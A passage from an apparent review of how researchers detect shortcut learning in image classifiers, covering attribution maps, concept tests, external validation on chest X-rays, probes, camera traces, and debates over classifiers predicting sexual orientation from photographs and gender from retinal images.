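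|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of the faulty networks marked the tag, but so did the maps of networks that ignored it, and for images of dogs the two were hard to tell apart. A bright patch over the lashes would therefore be poor evidence that a gender classifier uses them. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for someone who knew about the blur.

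Adebayo and colleagues imitated a user who doesn't know the cue by comparing the maps of faulty and normal networks on pictures without the cue. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. They conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem. The low values are hard to interpret because the maps did differ, but maps from two normal networks trained separately would also differ somewhat.

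In a more direct experiment, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them learned beforehand that the classifier might use a misleading cue. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty classifier.

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
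|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the classifier. The explanations may have raised some doubt in the others, since people with SmoothGrad maps gave a normal classifier a median rating of 4. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and might not stop anyone from using the classifier.

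The concept scores came from a method called TCAV. A researcher supplies example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and the software finds the direction in the network's features that separates these examples from other pictures. It then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class. When the researchers included the tag and the stripes in the list of concepts, TCAV detected both with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it struggled with the blur. When they left the planted cue out of the list, the scores for the remaining concepts didn't distinguish the faulty network from the normal one.

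To find the shortcut in the iris case, someone would have had to include makeup among the features they tested. That takes less insight than suspecting makeup, because a researcher could list everything visible in an eye photograph, including lashes, lids, reflections and makeup, and test them all.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human user with a second classifier. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

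It identified faulty networks with 72 to 83 percent accuracy from attribution maps and 80 to 89 percent from influential training pictures. Guessing would give 50 percent. It often succeeded even on pictures without the cue. For such pictures from the affected class, accuracy from maps was 84 to 90 percent.

The two studies are compatible, because a person may not be able to see a statistical difference between maps. But Cardozo and colleagues could train their second classifier only because they had made the faulty networks themselves and knew which ones were faulty. A researcher who has one gender classifier and doesn't suspect a shortcut has no networks already known to be faulty to use as training examples.

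### Tracing a decision to the training pictures

A shortcut may be easier to find in the training pictures than in a picture the network gets wrong. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep pictures. The test pictures had no square, and the network often labeled sheep "cow". Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in one of these mislabeled pictures, which didn't help explain the error, because the cause was the missing square.

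Their method first finds the training pictures that most affected the answer. Each picture would push the network's weights in some direction if training continued on it. The method compares the direction for the test picture with the direction for each training picture:

S = cos(∇L_test, ∇L_train)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. S is near 1 if training on one picture would also help with the other, and negative if it would hurt. The method then calculates how S would change if each pixel of the training picture changed slightly, and maps the pixels that affect S most. For the mislabeled sheep, the most influential training picture was a sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

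Bacha and George also tested whether the highlighted pixels matter. For each of 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures, they trained the network for one more step on only part of the training picture. Keeping the most highlighted fifth of its pixels lowered the error measure for the test picture by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random fifth raised it by 0.083. In another experiment, they put a colored patch on a growing share of dog pictures. As the share rose, the network labeled more ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the highlighted pixels fell inside the patch.

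If a classifier labeled a woman without makeup "man", the method might return training photographs of women with heavy mascara. Seeing several of these side by side, someone who had never considered makeup could think of it, which they could not do from the map of the woman's own photograph. But mascara is a much harder case than a vivid square that always sits in the same corner, and the maps would still mark only where the lashes are.

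### What the errors have in common

Another approach starts from the classifier's mistakes. Domino, a method Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, uses the errors and the correct labels to find groups of pictures on which the classifier does badly. Someone then looks for a feature that the pictures in each group share.

This could have worked on the Notre Dame photographs, because a makeup shortcut fails on women without makeup. The invented classifier described earlier correctly labels 82 percent of men, 90 percent of women with makeup and 60 percent of women without. In a test set of 300 photographs, it makes 60 errors, 24 of them on the 60 women without makeup. These women account for a fifth of the photographs but two fifths of the errors. A researcher who compared the misclassified women with the correctly classified ones might well notice that their lashes looked different.

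Tapia and colleagues did a version of this by hand when they tagged their photographs for visible problems and identified mascara as a source of errors. Errors show where a shortcut fails, but measuring how much it contributes to the correct answers takes further work. The search also depends on exceptions in the data. If every woman in the photographs had worn makeup, the shortcut would have caused few errors.

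Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, point out that a group of errors isn't enough to tell which cue caused them or where it is. Their method combines errors with attribution maps. It needs three networks: the one being tested, a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as gender in a hair-color task.

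For each picture, the software divides each of the three maps into a grid and ranks its cells by relevance. It then checks whether the examined network's ranking resembles the attribute network's, after subtracting what the reference network's ranking can explain. Cells that contribute to the remaining resemblance form a shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the reference and attribute networks gives a map of evidence for the intended task. The software sorts the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, and a picture can belong partly to several.

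Achara and colleagues deliberately trained networks on unbalanced versions of five datasets. Of the ten celebrity photographs that best matched one pattern, the network misclassified nine, and nine showed men. They also used the patterns to rank new pictures by risk of error, and on every dataset the riskiest fifth contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors.

With a vision transformer, blacking out the shortcut regions narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups by 7.3 percentage points on chest X-rays but widened it by 7.9 on tissue samples. Adjusting the network's internal features worked better. The gaps on the five datasets started at 24 to 42 points and narrowed by 6.5 to 20.3 points after five rounds. Shortcuts that involve staining or image quality were harder to suppress because they are spread over the whole picture. The brightness difference that mascara causes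 could be hard to suppress for the same reason.

The method can locate a shortcut only after someone has named the attribute, so it could not have first identified makeup as a possible shortcut. Achara and colleagues suggest using error searches such as Domino to find candidates, then examining them one at a time. Examining makeup would still require new photographs, because the balanced training data should include men wearing makeup.

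## Tests on data from elsewhere, and the difference between encoding a cue and using it

Some shortcuts depend on a peculiarity of the place where the training data came from, such as the way one hospital marks its X-rays. Researchers can catch these without guessing the cue first by running an external test, which uses data from another place, other equipment or another population. But a classifier can pass the test if the same confound, such as makeup, exists in both datasets. If the classifier fails, the test doesn't show which cue was responsible or whether a shortcut was involved.

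Researchers often try to identify the cue by checking whether a network's internal features encode it. That isn't enough either, because a network can encode a cue without using it to make its predictions.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia, using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on new patients. The table gives the AUCs.

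| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and at Mount Sinai each did significantly worse at the other hospital than at their own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those AUCs are uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

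The network trained on both hospitals had the highest score, 0.931, but only when the test mixed X-rays from the two. On X-rays from either hospital alone, it did no better than a network trained only on that hospital's X-rays. A network could raise its score a lot on the mixed test by recognizing the hospital, because 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent of those from NIH.

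Zech and colleagues measured how well the hospital alone predicted pneumonia. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. In about 73 percent of the pairs used to calculate the AUC, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25 percent, both come from the same hospital, so the rule ranks them equally and the pair counts as half. That gives 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86.

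A network trained to recognize the hospital was right for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

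Data from a single hospital could have had the same problem. Another network perfectly separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterward.

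These results show that the hospital was a usable cue, but they don't show that the pneumonia networks used it. To test that, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5 percent in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (percent) | Pneumonia at NIH (percent) | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
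|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new patients from the same two hospitals. Nothing else about the task had become easier, so the networks must have been using the hospital as a cue. They did no better on patients from Indiana and may have done worse, though 39 cases are too few to measure a decline well.

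### COVID-19 and the markers on the X-ray

Each hospital in the pneumonia data had patients with and without pneumonia, but early COVID-19 datasets mostly took X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 from separate collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset this way, combining an online collection of 408 X-rays, mostly copied from scientific publications, with 112,120 from NIH. They built a second dataset from two collections, both from the Valencia region of Spain. They then trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other.

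On new patients from the training dataset, the AUC was above 0.99 in both cases. On the other dataset, DeGrave and colleagues report, it fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, describes accuracy as "reduced by half". Only the networks' advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, roughly halved. It fell by 47 percent in one direction and 60 percent in the other.

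DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks did no better on the outside data. Counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only when a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it made the labels more like those in the online collection, but this didn't help either.

The researchers then looked for the cues using attribution maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. To test the markers' effect, they swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. For the negative X-ray, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 percent. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few had as large an effect.

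With the other marker, however, the positive X-ray's estimated probability fell only from nearly 100 percent to just under 99. The marker clearly influenced the network, but something else in that picture was enough to keep the answer the same. It could have been the disease or another confound, such as the position of the shoulders, which also affected the output when the researchers moved them.

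Joseph Janizek, quoted by the Allen School, uses the term "worst-case confounding" for data in which every positive case comes from one dataset and every negative case from another. Methods that reduce reliance on a confound need some examples where the confound and the label disagree, and such data has none. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek and DeGrave recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases. The pneumonia results suggest a stricter rule, since the source hospital was still a strong cue when two hospitals supplied both but had different pneumonia rates.

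The Notre Dame iris datasets already follow this advice, because the university photographed both men and women. A classifier therefore can't predict gender from where a photograph was taken, but it could still use makeup, which correlates with gender within the university.

### When the confound is in both places

What an external test can reveal about a shortcut depends on where the confound is present:

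| | Confound also at the test site | No confound at the test site |
|---|---|---|
| **Confound at the training site** | The shortcut still works, so the classifier passes | The shortcut fails and accuracy falls |
| **No confound at the training site** | The classifier had no such shortcut to learn, but the unfamiliar cue may still confuse it | Accuracy should hold, as far as this confound is concerned |

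Only the upper right cell reveals the shortcut. The perfect makeup detector described earlier would keep its 80 percent accuracy at any site with the same makeup habits. If only 40 percent of the women at the second site wore makeup, accuracy would fall to 70 percent, and a researcher might attribute the drop to a different camera. So Bobeldyk and Ross's good results on Notre Dame photographs, after training on West Virginia University photographs, are weak evidence against a makeup shortcut.

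Some medical confounds are present at nearly every hospital because doctors treat patients in similar ways. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube, do well on treated patients at every hospital, and then miss the condition in an emergency department, where the patient doesn't have a tube yet.

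DeGrave and colleagues make the same point about their external scores of 0.70 and 0.76. They found that networks could learn to recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray passed through the chest from front or back, and still do so on data from elsewhere. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, it could account for some of the remaining accuracy. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible but goes beyond their evidence, because they showed that the cues were available in both datasets without measuring how much the COVID-19 networks relied on them.

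To choose a good test site, researchers need to know which confounds it has. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looks for them with "detectives", which are classifiers that respond to a single cue, such as the sharpness of an X-ray. If a detective can separate positive cases from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents software that summarizes a large collection and picks out X-rays for a person to check before anyone trains a classifier.

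The most informative external test of a classifier that predicts gender from the iris would use photographs from a place where no one wears eye makeup, or of people who have all removed it. Testing at another university with the usual makeup habits would add little evidence about whether the classifier relies on mascara, even with many more photographs.

### Other reasons for a fall in accuracy

Accuracy can fall at a new site even if the classifier uses only the intended signal. The new camera may take blurrier pictures, or the new patients may have milder disease. The new site's labels may also follow different criteria. Zech and colleagues' software labeled a Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. A classifier can also score higher on outside data than on data from its own site, for example if the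 outside dataset contains only clear cases.

Performance can also fall between sets of patients from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two such sets, collected over different but overlapping periods. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which had supplied the training data, and 0.67 on the second.

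To tell whether a classifier scores lower at a new site because the images there are harder to judge or because what it learned doesn't transfer, one can train a second classifier at that site and compare their scores. The pneumonia network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH, a loss of 0.085. But a network trained at NIH scored only 0.750 there, so NIH X-rays seem to be harder to judge, and only 0.033 of the loss comes from having trained elsewhere. In the other direction, the NIH network lost 0.055 at Mount Sinai but scored 0.107 below the network trained there, so the drop alone understates the disadvantage of having trained elsewhere.

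This comparison has a weakness, because the local classifier may be using a shortcut specific to the local data. In the COVID-19 study, the local networks scored above 0.99 on both datasets, but those scores were inflated and so don't show how hard the task is.

A small fall is hard to interpret too. *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts pictures of the throat into low and high risk. Its AUC was 0.89 on pictures from the original source, 0.85 on pictures from Greece and 0.88 on pictures from Spain, and neither difference was statistically significant. This rules out heavy reliance on something peculiar to the original source, but the classifier could still be relying on the effects of a habit that doctors in all three places share.

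### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's internal features. Researchers keep the network fixed, collect its features for many pictures, and train the probe to predict, say, whether the person is wearing makeup. If the probe does much better than guessing on new pictures, the features encode makeup.

This doesn't show that the network's answer depends on makeup. Suppose a network describes each eye with two numbers, and that putting on mascara changes them by **d** = (0, 2). The network computes its gender score as a weighted sum with weights **w** = (3, 0), and a probe for makeup uses weights **v** = (0, 1). Adding mascara then changes the two results by

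probe: **v** · **d** = 0 · 0 + 1 · 2 = 2
gender score: **w** · **d** = 3 · 0 + 0 · 2 = 0

The probe detects the mascara accurately, but the gender score doesn't depend on it. A real network has hundreds or thousands of features, which can hold a lot of information that the last layer never uses. Average brightness, for example, is probably encoded in the features of most networks, whatever their task.

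A failed probe isn't conclusive either. Most probes are linear, so they can miss a cue that the network encodes nonlinearly and that later layers might still use.

*SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents software that combines several kinds of shortcut test for medical images, notes that linear probes can often recover sensitive attributes from a network's features. Such a result is a good reason to test whether the network uses the attribute, though it is often mistaken for proof of a shortcut.

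### Changing how strongly a network encodes the cue

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, designed such an experiment. They wanted to know whether networks that diagnose chest X-rays use the patient's age as a shortcut. Age is a difficult case because it really does affect the risk of many diseases, so using it isn't always wrong. They therefore counted it as a shortcut only if it made the network's errors more uneven between ages without improving its performance much. The test has five steps:

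1. Train a network to diagnose a condition, such as effusion (fluid around the lungs).
2. Fix its features and train a linear probe to predict age. The probe's average error, in years, measures how strongly the network encodes age.
3. Measure how unevenly the network performs. The researchers fitted one curve for how the chance of detecting the condition changes with age, and another for the chance of a false alarm. The average steepness of the two, s, is 0 if neither changes steadily with age. Over ten years, the odds change by a factor of about e^(10s).
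4. Train many more versions of the network with a second output that predicts age. If training rewards the shared features for helping this output, they encode age more strongly. If training penalizes them for it, they encode age less. The researchers used 25 settings and trained five networks with each, for 125 in all.
5. Check whether the networks that encode age more strongly are also more uneven. The researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 or −1 if the two orderings match perfectly or are exactly reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

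Since a small age error means strong encoding, a shortcut should produce a negative correlation. To check the test, Brown and colleagues also ran it on two altered versions of the effusion data. In one, they removed patients so that the remaining patients with effusion were about 11 years older on average than those without. In the other, they matched the ages.

| Data | Average age gap (years) | Rank correlation | Sign of a shortcut? |
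|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, ages matched | About 0 | 0.12 | No |
| Effusion, original | 3 | −0.22 | Weak |
| Effusion, gap enlarged | 11 | −0.67 | Strong |
| Acne, in skin photographs | 19 | −0.18 | Not significant |

The effusion results came out as they should if the test works. They are also the clearest evidence that encoding a cue is different from using it. Brown and colleagues selected networks whose age error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, so all encoded age about equally well and the probe alone would not have distinguished them. Yet the odds changed by only 1.6 percent per decade of age in the networks trained on matched ages, compared with 47 percent in those trained with the enlarged gap.

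Brown and colleagues present acne as the opposite case. Acne patients were much younger than the others, the network encoded age, and it performed very unevenly across ages, but changing the encoding made no significant difference. They suggest other causes for the unevenness, such as acne looking different in older people. This conclusion is less certain than the effusion results. The correlation for acne, −0.18, is almost the same as the −0.22 that they count as a shortcut in the original effusion data, and with a little over 100 networks in each analysis, chance could easily produce a difference that small. The test therefore doesn't rule out a weak shortcut for acne.

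The test also found a shortcut through patients' recorded race in a network that detects enlarged hearts. In that case, some of the alternative networks from the test were more even across racial groups and just as accurate, so one of them might replace the original.

The method requires settings that produce networks encoding age to widely varying degrees, from hardly at all to nearly as much as a network trained only to predict it. The attribute must also have been recorded, and each group needs enough patients for the unevenness to be measurable. Penalizing the features for encoding age may damage them in other ways, and a network that gets worse for everyone can look more even. Brown and colleagues guarded against this by excluding networks with an AUC below 0.8. The correlation shows whether a shortcut is present, but not how much of the performance depends on it.

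Researchers could run the same test for mascara by adding a second output that predicts makeup. They would then compare how strongly each network encodes makeup with how much its accuracy at predicting gender differs between women who wear makeup and women who don't. In the Notre Dame data, only women wear makeup, so features that help predict makeup across the whole dataset also help predict gender, and penalizing those features would remove legitimate information. To avoid most of this problem, researchers would need to train the makeup output only on photographs of women.

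### Traces of the camera

Cues that people can't see can still affect a network. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the traces that cameras and image software leave in pixels, such as those from JPEG compression, and their effect on vision encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into features for other programs to use.

They measured encoding and use separately. For encoding, they trained linear probes to predict how a picture had been compressed or resized, or which company made the camera. For use, they classified the object in each test picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labeled collection. In one run, pictures of the correct kind of object had the same compression as the test picture, and all others had a different one. In the other run, they reversed this. An encoder that ignored compression would give the same accuracy in both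 runs, so the difference in accuracy measures how much compression interferes with classification.

To find the cause, they assigned each class of object in ImageNet one of 22 compression settings, then recompressed the training pictures, varying the share that received their class's setting. When the setting was unrelated to the class, a probe could barely predict the setting. As the link grew stronger, the probe improved and the interference increased. Accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed by the same scheme as the training pictures. Compression was the only difference between those two tests, so the networks were using it to recognize objects.

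The paper therefore shows that networks use these traces as well as encode them, at least where the researchers had strengthened the link themselves. In a network with ordinary training, the interference was much smaller, at 2.7 percentage points for compression, 4.2 for resizing and 3.5 for camera type. Even these figures come from an extreme setup, in which every competing picture shares the test picture's trace.

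A probe can also mislead in the other direction, as the camera results show. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures, in which the link between subject and camera settings was weaker than usual, normal or stronger than usual. Interference was consistently highest when the link was strongest, but the probe results were "less conclusive".

Comparing their two remedies supports the same conclusion. The first blurred and recolored pictures during training, and the second adjusted the finished network's features so that a probe could no longer detect the compression. A probe identified the camera's maker 21.4 percent of the time after the first remedy and 19.4 percent after the second, but the interference from camera type was 1.6 points after the first and 2.3 after the second. These differences are small, and a camera's maker isn't the same as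 its type. Still, a researcher who compared the remedies only by probe results would have preferred the one that left more interference.

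## Telling an unexpected real signal from a confound: faces, retinas and X-rays

A neural network can make a seemingly implausible prediction without relying on a shortcut. Eye doctors see no difference between men's and women's retinas, but a network can tell them apart about nine times in ten, and the obvious confounds can't explain its accuracy. Networks have also predicted sexual orientation from dating photographs and self-reported race from X-rays. Those predictions beat chance on new data too, but grooming, lighting or camera settings may explain much of their accuracy.

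### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, used 35,326 photographs of white Americans from public dating profiles. They ran each face through VGG-Face, a network that had learned to recognize individual people, and trained a simple classifier on its features. With one photograph per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five, it was 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges reached 0.61 and 0.54 when picking the gay person from a pair of faces.

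In *Author Note*, their reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men their classifier rates most likely to be gay, 47 are, so its AUC of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91 percent of the people it calls gay are gay.

A second classifier used only the positions of points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the line of the jaw. With five photographs of each person, it scored 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. Wang and Kosinski linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face, so the intended signal for that explanation is face shape. They also presented the study as a warning about privacy, which applies much the same whether a classifier relies on the jaw or on glasses.

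Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, argued that the classifier could be using makeup, glasses, facial hair and camera angle. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians. Given one woman from each group, you could guess that the one with eyeshadow is straight, and toss a coin if both or neither wear it. If a share a of straight women and a share b of lesbians wear eyeshadow, this rule is right in a share

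½ + (a − b)/2

of pairs. It was right in 63 percent of them, which implies a difference of about 26 percentage points between the groups. Answers to six more questions, on things like lipstick and hair length, raised the figure to 70 percent, close to the network's 71.

So grooming could account for the result for women, but the survey doesn't show that the classifier used it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no such figure for men, on whom the classifier did better. They attribute the differences in face shape to camera angle. A camera held low makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and they suggest that straight men tend to take selfies from below and straight women from above. In the average faces, the nostrils of straight men and lesbians were more visible, which fits this explanation.

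Kosinski and Wang answer that VGG-Face had learned to recognize the same person in different photographs, so it should mostly describe fixed features. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that a classifier using VGG-Face features could tell happy faces from neutral ones 92 percent of the time. Kosinski and Wang also got similar results on Facebook pictures, but people choose those too, so the same confounds are probably present. Their heatmaps show that the classifier responded to the face rather than the background, but they can't separate the shape of an eye from the makeup on it. Their best evidence is that a classifier given only the outline of the face scored over 70 percent for men and over 60 percent for women. A jawline is hard to change, though a beard or a low camera can change how it looks.

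In a master's thesis, *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) repeated both methods on 20,910 photographs from dating sites. With one photograph per person, the AUC was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, or 0.62 and 0.72 from facial points alone. The original classifiers had done better on men. The outline of the face was one of the least informative parts, though it had been one of the most informative in the original study. This is some evidence against an explanation based on face shape, but Leuner's photographs also came from many more countries and ethnic groups, which could account for the difference.

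Leuner then shrank each picture to 5 by 5 pixels, too few to show any facial feature. The AUC was still 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women. Brightness and color therefore predict sexual orientation in these photographs, but they could reflect skin, makeup, lighting or how a website processes its pictures.

The source website is a serious possible confound. All the photographs of straight people came from one dating site, while about 91 percent of the photographs of gay people that Leuner downloaded came from two sites for gay users only. If the sites compressed pictures differently, a classifier could beat chance by recognizing the site, much as COVID-19 classifiers could recognize the source of an X-ray. Repeating the test with photographs from only the first site would have removed this confound.

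Leuner writes in the abstract that the classifiers are "invariant" to changes in makeup, but the evidence for this is two photographs of one woman. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell had each posed for two pictures, one styled to look stereotypically straight and one stereotypically gay, and only the woman's pair differed in makeup. All of Leuner's classifiers gave both pictures of each person the same label. Leuner calculates a 1 in 512 chance of this happening by luck, treating every label as a coin toss. But two pictures of the same person have a lot in common, so a classifier could respond to makeup and still label them the same way.

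In Leuner's data, 57 percent of straight men and 44 percent of gay men had facial hair. Balancing the two groups for facial hair barely changed the AUC, so facial hair explains little of the result for men. Balancing them for glasses also made little difference, but about 20 percent of each group wore glasses, so there was little to balance. Among women, 20 percent of lesbians and 4 percent of straight women wore glasses, which could have affected the result, but Leuner had too few straight women with glasses to test this.

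A second replication, Dawei Wang's *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), avoids the problem with the websites by taking everyone from a single dating site. It also keeps each person's photographs together when dividing the data. The AUC was 0.66 for men and 0.70 for women. A classifier that used only 12 measures of expression, head angle and glasses scored 0.55 for men and 0.61 for women.

Dawei Wang also trained classifiers on pictures with the middle covered. These classifiers beat chance even when the visible border made up only 3.3 percent of the picture, and so did classifiers trained on a single pixel of average color. Gay men's pictures were brighter than straight men's, and lesbians' pictures were darker than straight women's. The background differed in brightness about as much as the face did, which suggests that the difference came from lighting or the choice of photograph rather than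 skin.

These tests show only that the cues were available. The effects are also smaller than the dissertation suggests. For pictures of 16 by 16 pixels, the AUC was 0.62, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The dissertation calls this result "huge" and gives a difference of 2.36 standard deviations for women.

Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. The studies confirm that dating photographs predict sexual orientation better than chance, but not that face shape is the reason. There is also an unresolved question about the original data. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes an anonymous reanalysis that shuffled the shared data, repeated the selection of photographs and got AUCs below 0.57. Gelman had not checked the reanalysis,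 and a mistake that separated the faces from their labels during the shuffling could also have produced the low AUCs.

The most useful test would use laboratory photographs with the same lighting, angle and expression, and no makeup. As of 2026, nobody appears to have published one. *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) objects to studying the recognition of sexual orientation apart from its social context. That is a good objection if the question is how people recognize one another, but the hormone theory is about the shape of the face, and testing it requires removing the social signals.

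### Gender from photographs of the retina

A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye, seen through the pupil. It includes the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, the blood vessels that branch out from it, and the fovea, a small pit that provides sharp vision. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of 284,335 patients and predicted gender with an AUC of 0.97. If the network's scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff would label about 91 percent of people correctly.

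The AUC was the same for two groups of new people. The 12,026 volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British health study, were mostly white and non-diabetic. The 999 patients from EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease, were mostly Hispanic. A confound tied to disease or ethnicity would have to work equally well in both groups to produce this result. But the training photographs came from the same two sources, so this was not an external test.

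For *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a network only on UK Biobank photographs and got an AUC of 0.93. They then tested it on 252 photographs taken with a different camera at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 percent, mostly because of patients with disease at the fovea. The network was right for 69.4 percent of those patients and 85.4 percent of the others.

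The prediction transferred almost fully to healthier eyes, but the new camera came from the same manufacturer, and Korot and colleagues could not rule out that some people were in both datasets. They also infer that the fovea is important for the prediction. This is less certain, because patients with foveal disease may also have damage elsewhere in the retina or blurrier pictures. Comparing them with patients whose disease lies away from the fovea would help test the inference.

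Other groups have predicted gender from the retina with different data and even a different instrument. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that Munk and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.80 with photographs of the retina. With optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to scan the layers of the retina, they reached 0.84 from single cross-sections and 0.90 from whole volumes.

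It is less clear which features the networks use. Poplin and colleagues showed eye doctors attention maps for 100 pictures without telling them what the network was predicting, and for gender the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc. But these maps came from smaller networks than the ones that scored 0.97. Korot and colleagues' maps highlighted the optic nerve and the large blood vessels. They also write that the doctors in Poplin's study repeatedly reported the macula, the area around the fovea. Attention maps are weak evidence anyway, because maps from faulty and normal networks can look much alike.

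Direct measurements are more useful. Korot and colleagues describe a study in which Yamashita and colleagues measured features such as the angles and paths of blood vessels in 111 photographs from a Japanese hospital. These features predicted gender with an AUC of 0.78, or about 71 percent accuracy by the same conversion as before. That is about half of the advantage over guessing that Poplin's network had. The comparison is rough, because the sample was small and the people in it were about 26 years old on average. Researchers have not yet agreed on a set of features that explains the rest of the network's advantage.

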